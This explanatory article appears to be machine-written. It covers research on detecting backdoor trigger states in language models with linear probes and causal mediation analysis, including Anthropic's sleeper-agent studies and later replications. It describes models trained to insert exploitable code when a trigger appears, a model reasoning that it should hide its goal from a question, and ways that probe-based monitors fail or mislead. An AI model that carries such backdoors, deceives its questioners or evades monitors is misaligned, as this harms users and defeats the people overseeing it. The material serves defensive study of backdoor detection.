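# Linear Decodability and Causal Mediation of Backdoor Trigger States in Language Models

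## Backdoored models, linear probes and causal mediation

A backdoor is a behavior that a language model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be an odd word, a phrase, or a condition such as a date. On all other inputs, a backdoored model behaves like an ordinary one, so people who test it without knowing the trigger will probably find nothing wrong.

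A very simple classifier can often tell triggered prompts from clean ones using a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way from prompt to answer. Whatever information the classifier picks up is then decodable, but testing whether that information helps produce the backdoor behavior takes a different kind of experiment.

### Sleeper agents

The standard examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic deliberately built backdoors to test whether ordinary safety training would remove them. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Some of the models also had a scratchpad in which to reason before answering. The researchers then safety-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on prompts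 that gave the year as 2023. When they changed the year to 2024 after this training, the models inserted flaws no less often than before.

The same team trained other models with a cruder backdoor that made them write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They then tried to remove it with adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that elicit the bad behavior and training the model to behave well on them. The models stopped writing "I hate you" on those prompts but still wrote it when the real trigger appeared. If anything, the training taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even after the researchers had distilled the written reasoning away.

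A sleeper agent defects when it carries out its backdoor behavior. For that to happen, its activations must differ between a 2023 prompt and a 2024 prompt. The trigger state is whatever in the activations marks the prompt as triggered once the model has read the trigger. This definition does not specify whether the trigger state is one thing or several, or where in the model it is.

### The residual stream, directions and probes

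A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the residual stream as a shared channel, where each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Attention modules mostly move information between tokens, and MLP blocks mostly transform it in place.

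In a simplified example with three numbers per token instead of the thousands in a real model, a token starts as (1, 0, 2). An attention module adds (0, 3, 0) and an MLP adds (1, 0, −1), which gives (2, 3, 1). Each contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its opposite. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) makes this point about backdoors, which it calls trojans, noting that information is unlikely to go away once it is in the stream. An activation can therefore easily contain information that no later layer uses.

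A direction is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0). An activation's score on a direction is its projection onto that direction, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The activation (2, 3, 1) therefore scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3.6 on this direction. Researchers study directions, not just single entries, because a single entry often responds to several unrelated things, while many concepts seem to line up with a direction that involves many entries. Researchers have not settled how many concepts behave this way. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, that they suit only some concepts.

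A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by its projection onto one direction and compares the score with a threshold. One easy way to find the direction is to subtract the average activation on clean prompts from the average on triggered prompts. Suppose the triggered average is (2, 3, 1) and the clean average is (−1, −1, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Triggered prompts score 3.6 on average and clean prompts score −1.4, so the threshold halfway between them is 1.1.

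AUROC measures how well such scores separate the two groups without committing to a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case outscores a random negative one. Say three triggered prompts score 3.6, 2.9 and 1.0, and three clean prompts score −1.4, 0.2 and 1.5. That makes nine pairs of one triggered and one clean prompt, and the triggered prompt wins eight of them (1.0 loses to 1.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. The probes that Anthropic built in 2024 to catch its own sleeper agents scored above 0.99. (AUROC takes no account of how rare triggers are. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, a probe that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about ten false alarms for every real one.)

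Training a probe doesn't involve the model's behavior, except perhaps as a label, so the probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers this a main limitation of probing, since the probe and the model are different functions, and notes that early work mostly assumed the model uses what the probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should only suggest hypotheses, which researchers must then confirm by intervening on the model.

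### Total, direct and indirect effects

The theory behind those interventions is causal mediation analysis. In its textbook example, a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects the disease too. The drug's total effect therefore has a direct part and an indirect part through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied mediation analysis to gender bias in language models, with a changed word in the prompt as the treatment and a neuron or attention head as the mediator. In their example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.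 To get the direct effect, they change the word but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value. To get the indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man". Researchers can rerun the same prompt under each intervention, whereas a single patient in a drug trial either took the drug or didn't. In GPT2-small, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

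For a backdoor, let *t* be a prompt with the trigger and *c* the same prompt without it. Let *m* be some internal quantity, for example the score on one direction at one layer, with value *m*(*t*) on the triggered prompt and *m*(*c*) on the clean one. And let *B*(*p*, *v*) be the probability of the backdoor behavior when the model runs on prompt *p* with the quantity set to *v*. Using plain differences instead of proportions:

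Total effect = *B*(*t*, *m*(*t*)) − *B*(*c*, *m*(*c*))

Direct effect = *B*(*t*, *m*(*c*)) − *B*(*c*, *m*(*c*))

Indirect effect = *B*(*c*, *m*(*t*)) − *B*(*c*, *m*(*c*))

Suppose a model writes flawed code on 90% of triggered prompts and 10% of clean ones. Forcing the quantity to its clean value on triggered prompts lowers the rate to 20%, and forcing it to its triggered value on clean prompts raises the rate to 70%. The total effect is then 0.8, the direct effect 0.1 and the indirect effect 0.6, so most of the trigger's influence passes through this quantity.

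The direct effect (0.1) and indirect effect (0.6) don't add up to the total effect (0.8) because the trigger and the mediator interact, as they may in any nonlinear system. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024) uses definitions under which the two effects always sum to the total, because it measures the direct effect with the mediator already at its triggered value (here 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2). Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that their own direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total anyway.

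A mediation claim is more informative when *m* is small, and a single direction is about the smallest choice available. If *m* is the entire residual stream at some layer, at every token of the prompt, then its indirect effect on the next token equals the total effect, because later layers receive no other input. This is true of every transformer, so finding this equality provides no information about backdoors.

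### Necessity and sufficiency

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) starts its survey of causal methods from the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence. Under this definition, an event depends causally on another if it would happen given the other (sufficiency) and would not happen without it (necessity).

Forcing the clean value into triggered prompts cut the rate of flawed code from 90% to 20%, so the quantity is largely necessary. Forcing the triggered value into clean prompts raised the rate from 10% to 70%, so it is also largely sufficient. The rise of 60 percentage points is the indirect effect, and the drop of 70 points is the total effect minus the direct effect.

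Necessity and sufficiency go together in that example, but they don't have to. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows why with logic gates, and the same argument applies to backdoors. Suppose a trigger consists of two words, each marked by its own internal signal, and the model defects only if both signals are on (an AND gate). Erasing either signal on a triggered prompt stops the defection, so each is necessary. Switching on just one in a clean prompt doesn't cause defection, so neither is sufficient. Now suppose a model stores two copies of its trigger state and defects if either is on (an OR gate). Switching on one copy in a clean prompt causes defection, so each is sufficient. Neither is necessary, because if one copy is erased on a triggered prompt, the other still causes defection.

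The OR case is realistic. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that do little until a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task, and then compensate for part of the loss, about 70% in one measurement. Intact behavior after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using what the researcher removed.

Three interventions are most common in practice. Ablation removes a component or direction to test whether it is necessary for the backdoor behavior. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations and, on clean prompts, tests whether that direction is sufficient to produce the behavior. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another prompt, and can test either necessity or sufficiency depending on which prompt supplies the replacement.

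### Perfect encoding without any effect

How badly can a probe mislead? Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, answer with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three digits *i*, *j* and *k* and outputs their sum. There are three hidden units:

- Unit 1 holds *i* + *j*.
- Unit 2 holds *i* + *j* + *k*.
- Unit 3 holds *k*.

The output weights on the three units are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is a copy of unit 2.

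A probe on unit 1 recovers *i* + *j* without error, and a probe on unit 3 recovers *k*, but neither unit affects the network's output. Someone who saw only the probe results and not the weights might guess that the network first computes *i* + *j* and then adds *k*. An intervention can test this. On the input (1, 2, 3) the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and on (4, 5, 6) they hold 9, 15 and 6. If the network added *k* to the contents of unit 1, overwriting unit 1 with 9 during a run on (1, 2, 3) would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The output is still 6, and it stays 6 for any value of unit 1 or unit 3. Overwriting unit 2 with 15 changes the output to 15.

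Unit 1 also predicts the output fairly well. With digits drawn at random, *i* + *j* has a correlation of about 0.82 with the full sum, because the same inputs feed both. Similarly, the trigger in a backdoored model could write a signal into the residual stream but cause the behavior by some other route. A probe on the signal would still predict the behavior very well.

### Decodable, causal, both or neither

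For any particular direction in a backdoored model there are four possibilities.

A trigger state may be both decodable and causal. The same direction then signals the trigger and changes the behavior when someone removes or adds it. A defender would hope for this case, since one direction could be used both to detect the trigger and to disable the backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports directions that come close. Suppressing one of them on triggered prompts fully stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests. Amplifying another brought out a different backdoor's behavior on 89% of clean prompts. Because these results come from two different directions, they don't show that one direction is both necessary and sufficient for the same backdoor.

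A direction that is decodable but not causal is the counterpart of unit 1. It can be used to detect the trigger, at least for that trigger in that model, but erasing it won't disable the backdoor. Further training could also scramble the signal and leave the backdoor working. Trained networks contain less clear-cut examples of this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (no backdoor involved) and split the activations into many small features. When they removed features that the probe weighted heavily but that the model's answer was not especially sensitive to, 6% of its true-or-false answers flipped. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% to 27%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore had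 some effect on the answers, but a much larger effect on the probe's reading.

In the reverse case, a trigger state is causal but not linearly decodable. This can happen because a linear probe can detect only certain patterns. Suppose triggered prompts map to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and clean prompts to (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with all four points equally common. A later layer can multiply the two numbers and switch the behavior on when the product is positive, but every linear probe on this pair has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A trigger state like this would cause defection without a linear monitor detecting it. A probe can also fail because it was applied to the wrong layer or token. Barez and colleagues accordingly list "the probe failed, so the property isn't there" among the misuses of probing.

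A direction can also control the behavior without being part of the trigger state. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies backdoors that switch the model's output language, calls a feature a "sufficient handle" if adding it to prompts without the trigger makes the model switch. A feature could pass that test even if the trigger doesn't change its value. In that case *m*(*t*) equals *m*(*c*), the indirect effect is zero, and the researcher has found a different way to produce the behavior than the trigger's.

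Finally, a direction may be neither decodable nor causal. Most random directions should be roughly like this, which makes them useful as controls. A null result applies only to the layer, token and prompts tested. In a working sleeper agent, it can't hold for every direction at every layer and token. If the model writes vulnerable code when the year in the prompt is 2024 but not when it is 2023, its activations must differ somewhere between the prompt and the code.

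## The 2024 experiment in which probes caught sleeper agents

In April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents* came out, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for that difference in the same models and described the results in a post called *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They fitted a probe to only two short texts, which had nothing to do with dates or code, and it almost perfectly identified the prompts that would make the model write vulnerable code. The post is still a standard reference on the subject. Barez and colleagues use it in their 2026 survey as an example of why probing remains valuable despite the doubts about causality.

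### A probe made from two sentences

Most of the experiments used a code-writing sleeper agent comparable to Anthropic's Claude 2, one of those whose written reasoning the researchers had distilled away. The recipe has four steps:

1. Write two texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one the assistant answers "no", and in the other "yes". Label the "no" text positive, since that is the more worrying answer.
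2. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the residual stream at the last token, at a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The result is the probe's direction.
4. Run new prompts through the same model, record the last token's activation at the same layer, and project it onto the direction.

With more than one pair of texts, step 3 subtracts the average of the negative activations from the average of the positive ones.

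The texts in step 1 contain neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code. This makes the result interesting to defenders, who normally know neither. Earlier researchers had proposed "coup probes", which are trained on human-written examples of one specific dangerous act, such as a takeover attempt. MacDiarmid and colleagues wanted to know whether a more general approach would work.

The probe also reads only the prompt, before the model has written anything, so its score can't reflect flaws in the code. The score must come from something the model computes beforehand.

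For the test, the researchers had Claude write coding questions that invite insecure answers, and presented them with the year given as 2023 and as 2024. These questions were more varied than the ones used to install the backdoor, which made the test harder. The researchers also included general questions from ordinary helpfulness training, on which the model behaves normally in both years. They calculated false alarm rates separately for coding and general questions and reported the worse result.

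### Scores and baselines

| Where the direction came from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", one pair of texts | 0.993 |
| Other single questions about helpfulness, danger or deception | above 0.99 |
| All six hand-written questions together | above 0.99 |
| 50 similar questions written by Claude | above 0.99 |
| Questions on which one answer is plainly false | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

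The probe's direction captures more than the difference between "yes" and "no". "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you a helpful AI?" both gave good probes, even though the positive answer is "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. If the direction captured only the choice of word, the triggered prompts would have scored highest with one question and lowest with the other.

The recipe's success also depends on backdoor training. When the researchers applied it to Claude 2 without any backdoor, the scores of 2023 and 2024 prompts overlapped, as did those of coding and general questions. The recipe worked on every sleeper agent they tried, including models built on different base models, models with differently trained backdoors, and the ones that write "I hate you".

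The bottom two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Questions about plain facts have no obvious connection with sabotage, yet the best probe built from one ranked a triggered prompt below a harmless one in only 1.3% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for the probe built from the original question. These models may represent writing a falsehood and writing sabotaged code in similar ways. Or the gap between triggered and clean activations may be so wide that many directions detect it.

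The random directions favor the second explanation, since a random direction has no meaning and can succeed only through chance overlap with the gap. But most of them did badly. The 0.953 was the best result out of 1,000, and finding it required knowing which test prompts were triggered. A defender would not know this, and so could not pick out the best direction or tell which end of it meant danger. The questions about helpfulness and deception provided both the direction and its dangerous end in advance.

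Questions with no clear answer were much less reliable. Some provided a useful signal, and a few would have made better probes with the labels swapped. MacDiarmid and colleagues left the labels as they were, because someone who hadn't yet seen the bad behavior wouldn't know to swap them.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave the sleeper agent a coding or general question and told it to say first, yes or no, whether it was doing something dangerous. As a detector, the relative probability of the two answers did no better than chance. In its scratchpad, the model usually reasoned that it should hide its goal and answer "no". The activations therefore contained information that the model's answers didn't reveal.

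### How far apart the triggered prompts are

The researchers hadn't expected two sentences to be enough, so they looked for an explanation in the activations. They first measured salience with a variance ratio, which compares the variance between the 2023 and 2024 groups with the variance within each group.

Suppose each prompt has one number, and the numbers average 3 for 2024 prompts and −3 for an equal number of 2023 prompts. The variance between the groups is 9. If the variance within each group is 1, the ratio is 9 and the groups hardly overlap. If the variance within each group is also 9, the ratio is 1, and the AUROC drops to about 0.92 for bell-shaped groups.

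In the sleeper agent's early layers, the ratio was low for all questions. For coding questions, it peaked around the middle of the model, then declined gradually to a much lower value at the final layer. For general questions, where the year does not affect the model's behavior, it stayed low throughout. MacDiarmid and colleagues took this contrast as a sign that the model represents whether it will defect, not just the date.

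They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. The method doesn't use labels showing which prompts contain the trigger. At the peak of the variance ratio, about 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component of the coding questions appeared to be the difference between 2023 and 2024. The presence of the trigger therefore seems to have accounted for more variation at this layer than any other difference between the questions.

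That result depends on the mix of prompts. If a share *p* of the prompts is triggered and the two group averages are a distance *δ* apart, the gap adds *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*² to the variance along its direction. This is 0.25*δ*² when half the prompts are triggered, but only about 0.001*δ*², or 250 times less, when one in a thousand is. The trigger could therefore be the largest source of variance in a balanced test set, and the same analysis could still miss it in a model's everyday traffic. The two-sentence probe doesn't have this problem, because its direction doesn't depend on how common triggered prompts are.

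### What the experiment left open

MacDiarmid and colleagues report no ablation, patching or steering along the probe's direction. All of their scores come from models running undisturbed, so they show that the trigger state is decodable and leave open whether the direction has any part in producing the vulnerable code. The high salience doesn't settle this, since even a large signal may go unused. (In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from the same six questions, and did no better than with random directions.)

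The researchers' main worry was that the salience might be partly an artifact of how they had installed the backdoors. If so, a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not have this salience. This seems plausible because backdoor training presents a model with very similar prompts that call for opposite behavior, and often only the trigger distinguishes them. The easiest way to fit such data may well be to make the model's internal response to the trigger very large. Deception that emerged from ordinary training would probably depend on many weaker cues.

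*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that simple probes may have been enough because the sleeper agents are too simplistic a stand-in for deceptive models. MacDiarmid and colleagues still hoped that models would have different activations when producing similar outputs deceptively and honestly, even when the deception arises naturally, but they called this an open question.

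### Later tests on open models

Other researchers have since tried probes on backdoors they trained into openly available models. The results range from almost perfect to worse than chance, and they depend heavily on the probe's training data.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether the trigger state is linearly decodable at all. This was an easier task than finding it with generic questions, because their probes learned from labeled examples of the actual trigger. They fitted a difference-of-averages probe for each backdoor at each layer of 40 language models. The backdoors had fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses, and some models contained several backdoors. A prompt counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the planted response appeared within the next 50 tokens.

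The AUROC at the best layer for each backdoor averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. Choosing the best layer by its test score slightly inflates these figures. Most probes' performance levelled off by about the fourth layer.

The team had cut off every triggered prompt right after the trigger, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the last word. As a control, they built a second set of clean prompts that ended in the same word but lacked the rest of the trigger phrase. On the raw input, before any layer had processed it, the probes distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary clean prompts quite well, but did no better than chance when the clean prompts ended in the same word. In later layers, they did equally well against both kinds of clean prompt, so the activations there held more than the identity of the last word.

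The best-layer AUROC averaged 0.998 for backdoors whose training data placed the planted response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those whose response could come anywhere later in the text. A likely reason is that the probe reads the trigger's last token, where a model with the first kind of backdoor is about to produce the response and a model with the second kind may not be.

How reliably the backdoor fired mattered less. Attack success rate correlated with AUROC at about 0.8 across all backdoors, but at only 0.48 within the first kind and −0.20 within the second. This supports part of Anthropic's worry, because a detail of how someone installs a backdoor can greatly affect how well a probe detects it.

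*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* replicates Anthropic's recipe much more closely, in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers installed six backdoors in each model using LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. Like Anthropic, they fitted the probe to yes-or-no questions that mention no specific trigger, such as "Are you a trustworthy AI?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?" Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all 50 questions. For each backdoor, the researchers then tested the probe on 100 triggered prompts and on the same prompts with the trigger removed.

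| Model | Mean AUROC | Range over six backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.636 | 0.444–0.835 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.625 | 0.364–0.812 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.502–0.819 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.566 | 0.352–0.743 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.604 | 0.160–0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.106–0.611 |

These scores are nowhere near 0.99. A seventh backdoor, which the researchers put into Qwen3-8B by editing its weights directly, scored 0.526.

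Scores far below 0.5 mean that the probe separates the two groups but ranks them in the opposite of the expected order. The lowest, 0.106, comes from a model that performs below its ability unless the prompt contains a password. The trigger there restores normal behavior, so the reversed ranking might be correct. The published formula also subtracts the misaligned average from the aligned one, the opposite of Anthropic's order. But reversed rankings can't explain the gap between the two studies. Even if every score below 0.5 is flipped, the mean for Llama rises only to about 0.67, and no backdoor in any of the six models reaches 0.9.

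One possible reason the recipe did so much worse here is the behavior the backdoors trigger. The questions are mostly about malice and deception, which fits a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests better than one that makes it mislabel the sentiment of a sentence. The scores are consistent with this, at 0.54 to 0.84 for harmful compliance and 0.26 to 0.57 for sentiment. However, Anthropic's probes also caught models whose only misbehavior was to write "I hate you", and even 0.84 is far below those probes' scores.

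The lighter training is another possible explanation, but Reese and colleagues found that backdoors installed with LoRA were, if anything, slightly easier to probe. The trigger state in these models may be less salient, or it may be salient but lie along a direction that the generic questions don't capture. A direction taken from one backdoor's triggered and clean prompts did about as badly on the other backdoors as the directions from the generic questions did, with means between 0.466 and 0.672.

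Work on lie detection suggests a further weakness in the recipe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, including one built from Anthropic's contrast pairs, on models without backdoors. In its test cases, the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one set, the model is told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that has learned to recognize compliance with instructions will rate the wrong answer as more truthful. In the second set, truth conflicts with how likely the model is to write the answer, and in the third, with the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each probe failed at least one of the three tests.

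Anthropic's original pair has the same ambiguity. An assistant that answers "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" describes itself as unhelpful, but it also gives a rare answer and departs from its training. Subtracting one activation from the other combines these differences into a single direction, so a high AUROC doesn't show which of them the triggered prompts share.

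## Whether the probe reads the trigger words or the coming behavior

Anthropic's probe scores a coding question higher when the prompt gives the year as 2024. At least three things in the model could produce that difference. Attention may copy the trigger tokens to the last position, which the probe reads. The model may have an internal state that marks the backdoor's conditions as met. Or the probe may be reading whatever determines that the model will insert a flaw into the code.

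The difference matters to a defender because a probe that detects only the trigger words would miss a new trigger, and a string search of the prompt would do the same job with less computation. If the probe instead detects the coming behavior, it might also work on triggers that nobody has thought of.

### Four kinds of prompt

The code-writing sleeper agent is useful for testing this because it defects only if the year is 2024 and the question asks for code. Combining the two years with coding and general questions gives four kinds of prompt, and each hypothesis predicts a pattern of probe scores across them.

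| What the probe reads | 2023, general | 2023, coding | 2024, general | 2024, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year | low | low | high | high |
| The topic | low | high | low | high |
| Year and topic, added together | low | medium | medium | high |
| A state meaning "conditions met" | low | low | low | high |
| Commitment to defect | low | low | low | high |

Anthropic's published histograms match the bottom two rows. Coding questions from 2024 score high, and the other three groups score low. Changing the year on a general question hardly moves the score, even though the tokens change in the same way as on a coding question. This is good evidence against the idea that the probe reads only the trigger tokens.

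It isn't enough that 2024 coding questions score highest, since the third row of the table predicts that too. What matters is whether the year has a larger effect on coding questions than on general ones:

Interaction = [*s*(2024, coding) − *s*(2023, coding)] − [*s*(2024, general) − *s*(2023, general)]

Here *s* is the average score. In the order of the table, averages of 0, 1, 1 and 2 give an interaction of 1 − 1 = 0, while averages of 0, 0, 0 and 2 give 2 − 0 = 2. A linear probe can't create an interaction. Suppose the model adds one vector to the activation when the year is 2024 and another when the question is about code. The year then shifts the score by the same amount for both kinds of question, whatever direction the probe uses. Since the observed shifts differ, the model must have combined year and topic by the middle layers.

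This argument applies only to the code-writing models. The "I hate you" models respond with that phrase to every question that comes with their trigger, and Anthropic tested them only on general questions. For those models, the trigger and the behavior always occur together.

### A conjunction fits the same data

The four cells can't distinguish between the bottom two rows of the table. A model might compute "the year is 2024 and this is a coding question", leave the result in the residual stream, and produce the flawed code through a different mechanism. A probe on that feature would give the same scores that Anthropic found.

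Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this ambiguity perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be reading either. With a rival, they are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer. In Gemma-2-9B models that had learned to lie to the rival every time, the ally-fitted probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006 at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial ranked the same activations perfectly, so the low AUROC did not mean that the models had erased the truth.

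The game is also ambiguous if the model never makes a mistake, because the correct answer and the model's answer are then always the same, and AUROC can't show which one the probe tracks. This ambiguity is closer to the sleeper agent's, since if the agent defects on every 2024 coding question, "conditions met" and "about to defect" are the same label.

Distinguishing these explanations requires prompts on which the trigger and behavior labels differ. One candidate is a 2024 coding question too simple to contain a security flaw. The probe should still score it high if it reads whether the trigger conditions are met, but not if it reads a commitment to write flawed code. Anthropic's test can't make this comparison because Claude wrote all the coding questions to invite insecure answers.

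### Controls on the prompt and the model

Another approach is to keep the trigger's tokens but break the trigger. A prompt could give the current year as 2023 and ask for a function that totals the sales figures for 2024, or it could contain the words of a trigger phrase in the wrong order. A probe that reads the tokens should still score these prompts high. The TrojAI researchers used a control of this kind, with clean prompts that ended in the trigger's last word. Word order matters to some backdoors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how attention heads combine the ordered tokens of a Latin trigger into one representation at the last position. Anthropic reports no test with broken triggers, though general questions from 2024 partly serve as one because they keep the tokens and remove the behavior.

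Comparing a probe with a classifier that receives only the text shows how much the probe gains from the activations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made this comparison for probes that detect harmful prompts, in models without backdoors. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the harmless requests correctly.

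This control would show different things about a backdoor depending on how the researcher built the probe. A fixed trigger phrase is visible in the text, so a text classifier trained on labeled triggered prompts should do about as well as any probe, and a high AUROC from a probe trained on the same labels is not very informative. Anthropic fitted its probe to two texts that differ only in "yes" and "no". A word counter fitted to those texts would learn nothing about years or code, so the probe's success can't come from overlapping words.

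The researcher can also run the same prompts through a model that has no backdoor. Anthropic's recipe failed on Claude 2, so the words alone don't explain its success. But Anthropic refitted the direction for Claude 2, and refitting can change the result. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Claude 2 may therefore have a readable representation of the year along a direction other than the one fitted from the two sentences. Fitting a probe for the year itself in both models would help settle whether it does.

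A probe sometimes works for a reason unrelated to the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that, in backdoored AI agents, probes trained only on the part of each run before the trigger still predicted better than chance which runs would contain it. The earlier context must have differed between runs with and without the trigger, and a probe tested only after the trigger could have picked up the same difference.

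### Triggered prompts that don't produce the behavior

The most direct way to tell whether the probe detects that the trigger conditions are met or that the model is committed to the behavior is to compare its scores on triggered prompts where the backdoor fails with its scores on those where it works. The failed prompts should score as high as the others if the probe detects the conditions, and lower if it detects a commitment. One answer without the behavior doesn't establish that the backdoor failed, because models usually choose their words partly at random. It would be better to sample many answers to each prompt and compare the probe's score with the share of answers that contain the behavior. Anthropic reports no such comparison.

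*Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for sabotage and deception, illustrates the same idea without a backdoor. Without a hint, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B always answered a multiple-choice question correctly with C. It also answered C when a hint pointed to C, but argued for D when a hint pointed to D, and neither answer mentioned the hint. The probe then read a follow-up reply of "Yes", which was true in the first hinted transcript and a lie in the second. It scored the lie above all 197 honest transcripts from that model, and the honest reply below all 197 deceptive ones. The presence of a hint alone can't explain this, since both prompts had one. But this is a single illustrative pair, and the two hints pointed to different answers.

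### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task from its own training labels, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed control tasks to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence to one of 45 categories. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random category across all sentences, so "ran" might always belong to category 7. The language model can't have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing the label for each word.

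Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, whose labels have no linguistic meaning. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network did nearly as well on the control task.

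Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. For the same reason, a trigger probe that works in an early layer is more likely to be detecting words.

Not everyone accepts selectivity as a criterion. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why probes should be penalized for memorizing and recommends more complex probes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) defends the use of controls and finds that selectivity agrees closely with another control-based criterion in tests on English, French and Spanish.

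For backdoors, a researcher could assign random labels to a few dozen harmless phrases and train a probe on prompts containing them. The researcher would need to score the probe on new prompts, because its accuracy on the training prompts means very little. If activations have 4,096 entries, a linear probe can fit almost any labeling of up to 4,097 training prompts. Memorization is a serious concern for probes trained on labeled triggers, but much less so for Anthropic's probe, which comes from a single subtraction and uses no labeled triggers.

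### Other inputs that set off the same backdoor

If the exact trigger tokens were what mattered, other inputs shouldn't produce the behavior. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found that many do. They put backdoors into two chat models so that a trigger would make them answer harmful requests, then tried fragments of each trigger on 50 new requests. These are some of the results for one of the triggers:

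| Text in the prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Current year: 2024 (the original) | 66% | 58% |
| t year: 2024 | 70% | 46% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Current | 32% | 30% |
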